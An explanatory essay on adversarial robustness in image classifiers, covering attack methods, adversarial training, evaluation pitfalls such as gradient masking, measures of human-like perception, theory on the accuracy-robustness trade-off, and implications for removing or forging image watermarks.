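# Adversarial robustness, accuracy and human-like perception in vision models, and what they imply for robust watermarking

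## What robustness, human-likeness and watermarking mean, and how they are measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to cause a mistake. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list ("panda", "school bus"). An attacker can make an ordinary classifier mislabel nearly every picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Because these changes don't fool people, many researchers suspect that the networks process images differently from people, and that networks with more human-like vision would be harder to fool. Robustness also matters for invisible image watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise a picture later, for instance as AI-generated. The detector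 is often a neural network too, and an attacker can try to fool it in much the same way.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues named the altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others, even those with a different number of layers or trained on different images. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the original and altered inputs as pictures that look identical to the human eye.

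Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Let x be the picture, written as a long list of numbers, y its correct label and δ the change that the attacker adds. The loss L is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker looks for

max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

that is, for the change that does the most harm among all changes no larger than ε, the perturbation budget.

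‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and two common ways to measure it are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. Image files usually store the brightness of each colour channel in steps from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to four steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

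A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing each value by 4/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum post, gives about 130 as the typical distance between two pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is the standard test bed. The attack therefore moves the picture less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two photographs.

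Both norms only approximate what people notice. If a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, the distance in either norm can be large, though nobody sees a difference. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) intended the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and left better notions of it to future research. A computer also can't check the part of the definition that mentions people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that software can search for inputs with a high loss, but only a person can say whether the result still looks normal.

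The search usually follows the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, moving every value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the picture back to the nearest point inside it. Both methods need full access to the network, which researchers call a white-box setting. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit pictures to the network and see its outputs.

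### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show how such small changes can matter. Suppose one tells dogs from cats by multiplying each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adding up the products, with a positive total meaning "dog". To push the total down, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each move lowers the score by ε times the absolute weight, so the whole shift is

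ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of values.

As a hypothetical example, if m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, changing one value shifts the score by about 0.00004, and changing all 150,528 shifts it by 5.9. A picture that scored +3, which means a 95% chance of a dog in a logistic model, now scores −2.9 and is classified as a cat with about the same confidence. On a 32 × 32 picture, with weights of the same size, the shift would be only 0.12.

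Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all weights are ±0.01 and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015, about 388 times smaller than the attacker's. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference in training. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Networks they trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples lowered the rate to 17.9%.

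They also tried the attack on a real linear model that separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people read the altered ones without difficulty. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the craft of hiding messages, because the model responds to even a faint signal that lines up with its weights and ignores much stronger signals that do not.

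This may not explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that it did, because designers build such networks to behave in a nearly linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the networks less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which counts against it. The arithmetic still shows how an attack with a tiny budget can have a large effect, but it does not explain why training should give weight to patterns that people ignore.

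### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and is meaningful only when the attack and its budget are specified. Ideally, it would count only the images on which no change within the budget causes an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Because a better attack might succeed where these failed, the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

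A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a standard model (one trained without adversarial examples) has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0.0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The top entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under the same budget.

What separates the two is mainly adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two opponents:

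min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst images the attacker could find instead of the originals. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Training therefore takes several times more computation, and Mądry and colleagues found that it also requires a considerably larger network. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. RobustBench now gives their method 44.04%, close to the original figure.

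ImageNet is harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 for the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard. Across the 30 robust ImageNet models compared, clean accuracy averaged 8.52 percentage points lower than that of standard models with matching architectures. The leaderboard has been static for some time, as the newest model in the whole collection dates from 2024.

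### AutoAttack and gradient masking

Since a weak attack makes any model look good, comparisons need a fixed and strong one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, supplied it with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, using the usual cross-entropy loss;
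- the same procedure with a different loss, built on the gap between the correct label's score and a rival's, and aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
- the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- the Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random modifications.

Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. All but two had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

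Much of the inflation came from gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust. For example, if a network gives the correct label a score of 5 and its only rival a score of 3, the softmax function converts these to a probability of 88% for the correct label. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged for every possible picture, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the gap between the scores is now 200 and the rival's probability is around 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the evaluator counts the image as robust. Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and dividing the scores by a constant let PGD work again. AutoAttack's second loss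 is a ratio of score differences, so any such constant cancels out.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described other sources of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defences break the gradient with unsuitable operations, some blur it with randomness, and some let it vanish or explode over many repeated computations. According to *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021), they found that seven of nine leading defences relied on such effects. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) repeats one warning sign from earlier work, which is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. The gradient-based attack should do better when the gradients are usable. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranked masking among the most common reasons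 why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

For this reason Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any model that has zero gradients, makes random choices, or solves an optimisation problem for each image. They also invite outsiders to test the listed models with attacks designed for each defence. Further attacks have lowered some models' measured accuracy. One entry fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under only two of AutoAttack's component attacks, with 30 restarts of the Square Attack. MeanSparse fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under a version of PGD adapted to it. Bunzel's leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so its true accuracy under attack may well be lower.

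### Measures of human-likeness

A researcher who calls a model human-like may mean that its internal activity resembles a brain's, or that its answers resemble a person's. A model can show one resemblance without the other, and there are several ways to measure each.

Neural prediction is the best-known measure of the first kind, and Brain-Score, a public library of tests, has made it routine. Experimenters record how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a set of pictures. They feed the same pictures to the model, fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of the model's units, and check the predictions on pictures left out of the fit. The recordings come from several stages of vision, from V1, which responds to edges and fine patterns, up to the inferior temporal cortex, which matters for recognising objects. A neuron's response to the same picture varies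 from one showing to the next, and people disagree with one another. Testers therefore often compare a score with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that variation.

Error consistency measures whether a model and a person answer wrongly on the same pictures. Raw agreement is not enough, because two good observers agree most of the time by being right. If both are correct on 80% of pictures, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. An observed agreement of 84% would give (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Zero means no more overlap than chance predicts.

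Shape bias is the tendency to classify an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict. It is tested with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which people mostly call a cat. The usual score is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so a model can score high even if most of its answers match neither. For example, a model that answers by shape for 20 of 100 pictures, by texture for 10, and with something unrelated for 70 has a shape bias of 67%.

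In similarity tests, people judge which pictures belong together. In a common version, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, and the tester checks whether the model's internal representation puts the other two closest together. Random guessing would match the person's choice one time in three.

These measures can disagree. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 144 models on 105 tests from the Brain-Score library, which sorts them into neural, behavioural and "engineering" groups. In every group, scores on some tests rose with robust accuracy across the models, while scores on others fell. Whether human-like models are more robust therefore depends on how human-likeness is measured. An average over all the tests can mislead because the engineering group includes standard ImageNet accuracy, so a better classifier can get a higher overall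 score without being more human-like.

### Image watermarks

Most modern methods for watermarking finished images use two neural networks. An encoder takes an image and a short message, say 32 bits, and returns an image that looks the same and carries the message. A decoder takes an image and returns the bits. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, describes the usual design. During training, a noise layer between the two networks distorts the marked image, for example by compressing or cropping it, so that they learn a signal that survives such changes. Other methods add the watermark while the image is being generated. TreeRing, for example, puts a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. A watermark carried by the content or layout of the finished image is called a semantic watermark.

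Many schemes also use a secret key, a random number that determines which pattern or message the detector looks for. Someone without the key should not be able to read the mark or write a valid one. When a neural decoder reads the mark, its weights can serve much the same purpose as a key, and an attacker who obtains them has the white-box access described above.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly reports as marked. The detection threshold is chosen to keep this rate acceptably low. Abud and colleagues treat each bit read from an unmarked picture as a fair coin flip. On that assumption, a detector that requires at least 28 of 32 bits to match wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in 100,000, so a platform that screened 100 million of them would flag nearly a thousand. Bits decoded from real photographs may not be random in this way, in which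 case the true rate differs from the calculated one.

Removal means making the detector miss a watermark, and forgery means making it report one that nobody put there. With the 28-bit threshold, an attacker who flips five of the 32 bits has removed the mark, even though 27 are still correct. A forger has to get 28 right. Both are versions of the maximisation problem above, with a decoder in place of the classifier, but a watermark remover isn't limited to changing each value by at most 4/255. Some of the attacks in WARP run the whole picture through an image generator, which can change every pixel by far more than that and still return a picture that looks fine. Abud and colleagues therefore score the damage with measures of image quality. They also test re-embedding, in which an attacker writes a second watermark over the first.

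### The chain of claims

Put together, these ideas suggest an attractive argument in three steps:

1. Better models, meaning more accurate ones, are more robust.
2. They are more robust because they see more as people do.
3. If such a model read a watermark, an attacker could remove the mark only by damaging the picture visibly.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* states the idea behind the second step most plainly: if a change to an image alters a robust classifier's answer, it should also alter a person's.

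Each step can fail on its own. Accuracy and robustness might rise together across a collection of models only because of a confounder, a third factor such as the training method that affects both. A high R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for, would not rule this out. Even if accuracy did make models more robust, the reason might have nothing to do with human vision, since adversarial training uses no human input beyond the original labels. Both steps could hold for classifiers and the last could still fail for watermarks, because a classifier has to recognise what people can see, while a watermark detector has to pick up a signal designed to be invisible to them.

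## Theory: can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The first is the share of images it misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The second, called the boundary error, is the share it classifies correctly until a change within the attack budget flips its answer. For the standard CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, nearly all of the error under attack is boundary error. Raising clean accuracy shrinks only the first part, so robust accuracy doesn't change if the boundary error grows by the same amount. Theorists have therefore asked whether both parts can be small at once and, if so, why ordinary training doesn't achieve this.

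### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers, or features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d₊₁₎ each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

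The first feature is strong but sometimes wrong. The others are weak because η is small. With η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But if there are d = 10,000 of them, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), the average predicts the label better, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it.

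Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average becomes −0.03y, with the same standard deviation, so its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

A cleverer classifier can't escape this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

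δp / (1 − p)

The proof works because the shift makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. An attacked example whose first feature is right then looks the same as an unaltered example of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can be right about the attacked one only if it is wrong about the unaltered one. With p = 0.95, the first feature is wrong for 5% of unaltered examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those, so it can withstand the attack on at most a fifth of the 95% whose first feature is right, or 19% of all examples. At 96% clean accuracy the limit rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the first feature.

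They also showed that, for linear classifiers and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. In this task, adversarial training gives up about five points of clean accuracy for almost complete robustness.

More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the bound assumes that no reliable feature is right all the time, and that the budget is large enough to shift each weak feature's mean to that of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored all pixels below a certain correlation. Standard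 training on only a few well-correlated pixels gave even better robustness than adversarial training. This supports the distinction between strong and weak features, though digits that a linear classifier can separate are much simpler than photographs.

### Real image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images don't satisfy the second assumption. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training picture and the nearest picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 brightness steps, while the usual budget is 8 steps. In three other image sets, the smallest distance was 3 to 36 times the usual budget after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

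If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. One such classifier measures how far a picture is from the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered picture is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays the same. This construction fails in the task of Tsipras and colleagues because normal distributions have unlimited tails, so the two classes overlap.

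I find this argument convincing about existence and much less so about practice.

The distances come from the pictures people collected, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these distances don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on every picture the classes could contain. The classifier in the proof also needs a full list of possible cats and dogs, which nobody has. If it has only a training set to compare against, a new picture of a cat may well be closer to some training dog than to any training cat, and the measured separation doesn't rule this out.

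Human vision is another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats it as proof, since people supply the labels and small changes to an image don't affect the labels they give. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. A classifier as robust as a person might then also be less accurate than a standard model.

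If an accurate and robust classifier does exist, current training methods are failing to find it, and experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest this. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training pictures but 43.5% on new ones, under a fairly weak ten-step PGD attack. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. With TRADES, a training method by Zhang and colleagues, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at about 84.5%. With plain adversarial training, it did not improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. All these networks had clean accuracy well below the standard network's 93.8%, so better regularisation reduced the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but did not eliminate it.

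### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

One reason why learning might miss a robust classifier is that the training data reward something else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from a picture, for example how furry it looks. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average of

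min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)

is above zero too, that is, if it still points to the right label after the worst change within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful only while nobody attacks it. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain non-robust features by building a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they would take a picture of a dog, choose "bird" as the target class, and add a small adversarial change that made a standard model classify the picture as a bird. They then labelled the picture "bird", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

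| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and fish. In the last row, which is the most informative, every dog might be labelled "bird" and every bird "ship", so a network that learned from what people can see would get real dogs and birds wrong. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the 43.7% must come from something in the small changes that also helps to classify ordinary pictures.

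In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each original picture and altered an unrelated one until it produced the same internal activity in an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the altered pictures was substantially robust. When they repeated the procedure using a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

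*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced several responses published in the online journal Distill. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the small changes can carry traces of robust features, which would explain a little of the accuracy in the random version. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed version controls for this, since its robust features point to the wrong class. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) examined the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede that this definition would include a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one, but they argue that such mixtures could not have taught the new networks to classify ordinary pictures.

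In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it too learned to classify correctly labelled ones. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Wrong labels can pass on what a model has learned even without adversarial changes, so good accuracy after training on them is weaker evidence for non-robust features than it first seems.

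Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't reflect any property of the data. They don't transfer between models, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Non-robust features may also be less general than the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found them of little use to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. When such networks were trained on robust features, they were also largely non-robust under AutoAttack.

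A narrower claim still holds. Under ordinary training with labels, some patterns that people can't see help predict the label, and networks use them. A network can become more accurate by learning more of these patterns, so higher accuracy doesn't imply robustness. This claim is also consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but any standard loss leads to an accurate and fragile one, and only robust training finds the robust one.

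### How much data robust learning needs

A classifier can also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form overlapping clouds of points around opposite centres. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples has to grow roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of values in a picture, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

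A hypothetical case shows how a classifier can be accurate without being robust, and how more training examples can help. Suppose each picture has 10,000 values that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 6. A linear classifier that uses the values of one example from the first class as its weights is right about 99.7% of the time, because the noise in the weights largely cancels over 10,000 values. An attacker can make the noise add up by choosing whether to raise or lower each value. The average absolute weight is about 4.9, so changing every value by 0.5 moves the score by about 24,000, while a typical picture scores only 10,000 in favour of the right class. If the weights are the average of 100 examples, the standard deviation of the noise in each weight falls to 0.6, and the same attack moves the score by only about 5,100, which the classifier withstands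 almost every time.

Here, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be both accurate and robust if it has enough training data. How many extra examples robustness needs depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed pictures whose values are all +1 or −1. Rounding each value in these pictures undoes any change smaller than 1, so the extra examples become unnecessary. Rounding also helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did.

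The extra pictures may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into a part that depends on correct labels and a part that depends only on whether the answer stays the same under small changes. Unlabelled pictures are enough to reduce the second part. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also attributes the loss of clean accuracy to limited data, and proves that extra examples labelled by a standard model can remove this loss in a simple regression problem without noise. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can help or hurt the clean accuracy of robust models, depending on the setting.

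*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a nearly perfect classifier was still fragile. The two classes were points on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so measuring a point's distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so misclassified points existed on both spheres. Tsipras and colleagues note that perfect clean accuracy would bring perfect robustness in this task. The network fell short of perfect accuracy even though it made no errors in the test.

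### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when there are very few examples. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear task in which one feature, equal to +r/2 or −r/2, determines the label and all the others are noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature. There are fewer examples than features, so the noise alone can separate the training set. Adversarial training moves each example towards the boundary along the informative feature, which makes that feature look less useful than it is. The feature's weight relative to the noise is proportional to r − 2ε, where ε is the perturbation budget used in training. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, this relative weight is a quarter of what standard training gives. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack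 but makes so many more mistakes on unperturbed examples that its robust accuracy drops.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack covered part of a picture with a 2 × 2 black mask. Adversarial training helped again when they used more pictures. Their theory concerns attacks that remove information about the object, such as masks or motion blur, and does not establish the effect for the small ℓ∞ changes that most benchmarks use.

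### What the theories predict for real models

If real images resembled the task of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 0.95, each point of clean accuracy above 95% would lower the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. The bound would allow clean and robust accuracy to rise together below 95%, and it would not apply to perturbation budgets smaller than 2η. Yang and colleagues' argument implies no such fixed limit, so robust models should lose less clean accuracy as training methods improve.

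According to the work on sample size, adversarially trained models with more data will often have higher clean and robust accuracy, with robust accuracy gaining more. The two would then correlate even if neither caused the other. Among standard models, the work on non-robust features gives no reason to expect more accurate models to be more robust, since the extra accuracy may come from patterns an attacker can reverse. Researchers who survey a mix of standard and adversarially trained models could therefore find a positive or negative correlation between accuracy and robustness, depending on which models they include.

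## Surveys of many models: accuracy against robustness

Several teams have compared accuracy and robustness across many classifiers, and their results disagree on whether more accurate models are more or less robust. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) found that more accurate networks were more robust, while *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that they were less robust. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of models compared, the attacks used and the way robustness was measured.

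### Opposite results from two early surveys

Cubuk and colleagues compared 9,360 networks from neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains each one briefly and uses the scores to propose better designs. Each network was trained for only ten passes over 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Half of the pictures in every training batch carried a one-step adversarial change, so none of the networks was a standard model. Robustness, measured as accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, rose strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of weights. Cubuk and colleagues suspect that Mądry and colleagues found larger networks more robust because those networks were also more accurate.

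High clean accuracy did not guarantee high robust accuracy, however. Among the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, robust accuracy varied over a range of 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Most of these networks therefore had similar robust accuracy, while a few were far from the rest. The search made use of those few and found a design that, after full training, had the same clean accuracy as the best design from an ordinary search (95.1%), was more robust, and had fewer than half as many weights.

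Su and colleagues compared 18 standard ImageNet models, including well-known ones from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% clean accuracy) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%). They did not fix a budget. For each picture they chose a wrong label at random and looked for the smallest change that made the model give that label. They used an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method for ℓ∞ changes, and for ℓ2 changes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the change small while pushing up the wrong label's score. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every picture, so a model counts as more robust if it takes a larger change to fool it. For the ℓ∞ attack they fitted the line

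smallest change = 0.029 × ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 0.062

where 1 is the full brightness range. The line gives 0.038 for AlexNet, or nearly ten brightness steps, and 0.011 for NASNet, or about three. Each halving of the error rate lowers the smallest change by about 0.02, or five steps.

This line is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six of the 18 models on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other model beats on both accuracy and robustness. A more accurate model there is always less robust, since otherwise it would beat its neighbour on both. Choosing these models therefore guaranteed a downward slope, so only the logarithmic shape is a finding.

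The other twelve models fit the trade-off less well. One small MobileNet, a network designed for phones, was one of the most vulnerable models in the survey, even though its clean accuracy of 59.1% was close to that of AlexNet, the most robust. Within families such as the ResNets, deeper networks were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ changes, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate (77.8% for the deepest, 75.6% for the shallowest). Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does.

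The two surveys also treated mistakes on unaltered pictures differently. Cubuk and colleagues' measure counts them against a model's robustness, which makes more accurate models look more robust. For example, if one model classifies 80% of pictures correctly and another 60%, and an attack fools each on half of the pictures it had right, their robust accuracies are 40% and 30%, although the attack was equally successful against both. Su and colleagues left out pictures that a model already misclassified, and they found the same trend on 327 pictures that all 18 models classified correctly.

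### How the attack budget changes the correlation

The built-in link is strongest when the budget is tiny. Cubuk and colleagues measured how much accuracy an attack removes, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, and found that for small budgets it grows as

A × ε^B

with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Since B is close to 1, doubling a tiny budget roughly doubles the loss. They found this in linear models, small networks and large ImageNet networks, and even in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

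Their explanation is based on the gap between a classifier's two highest label scores. A small attack narrows this gap by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and the classifier's answer changes when the gap closes. Some pictures have a gap close to zero, and slightly larger gaps are about as common, so the share of pictures with a gap below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold. The share of pictures whose answer the attack changes is therefore roughly proportional to ε.

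On ImageNet, attacks with a budget of 0.2 brightness steps lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points, depending on the model. If the loss is proportional to the budget, 0.02 steps would lower it by only 1 to 2.5 points. The models that Su and colleagues compared differ by 41 points in clean accuracy, so a survey using 0.02 steps would rank them almost exactly by clean accuracy, whatever their robustness. Even at 0.2 steps, a standard NASNet lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained networks. One-step adversarial training helped only at budgets above 0.2 steps. An ordinary image file can't store a change of 0.2 steps, so these comparisons provide little evidence about realistic attacks.

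A strong attack with a large perturbation budget reduces every standard model's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving almost no variation in robustness to correlate with anything else. A survey of standard models can show real differences in robustness only at intermediate budgets, where the result depends on the attack.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small networks all trained with the same standard procedure. It also ran search programs to find the most accurate design, without regard to robustness. The table compares the designs found by one of these programs, averaged over 100 runs, with the best score of any design in the collection. The pictures are from CIFAR-10 and the budget is 1/255. APGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

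| Attack | Designs chosen for clean accuracy | Best score of any design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 94.68% |
| Square Attack | 69.59% | 73.61% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 63.95% | 69.24% |
| PGD | 41.17% | 58.85% |
| APGD | 18.74% | 54.02% |

The design with the highest clean accuracy has nearly the best robust accuracy under the Square Attack but falls 35 points short of the best under APGD. A survey that used only the Square Attack or the one-step method could therefore conclude that accurate designs are also robust. The best scores may belong to different designs, though. Jung and colleagues also ran APGD only with the cross-entropy loss, which gradient masking can defeat, so the 54.02% may partly reflect masking.

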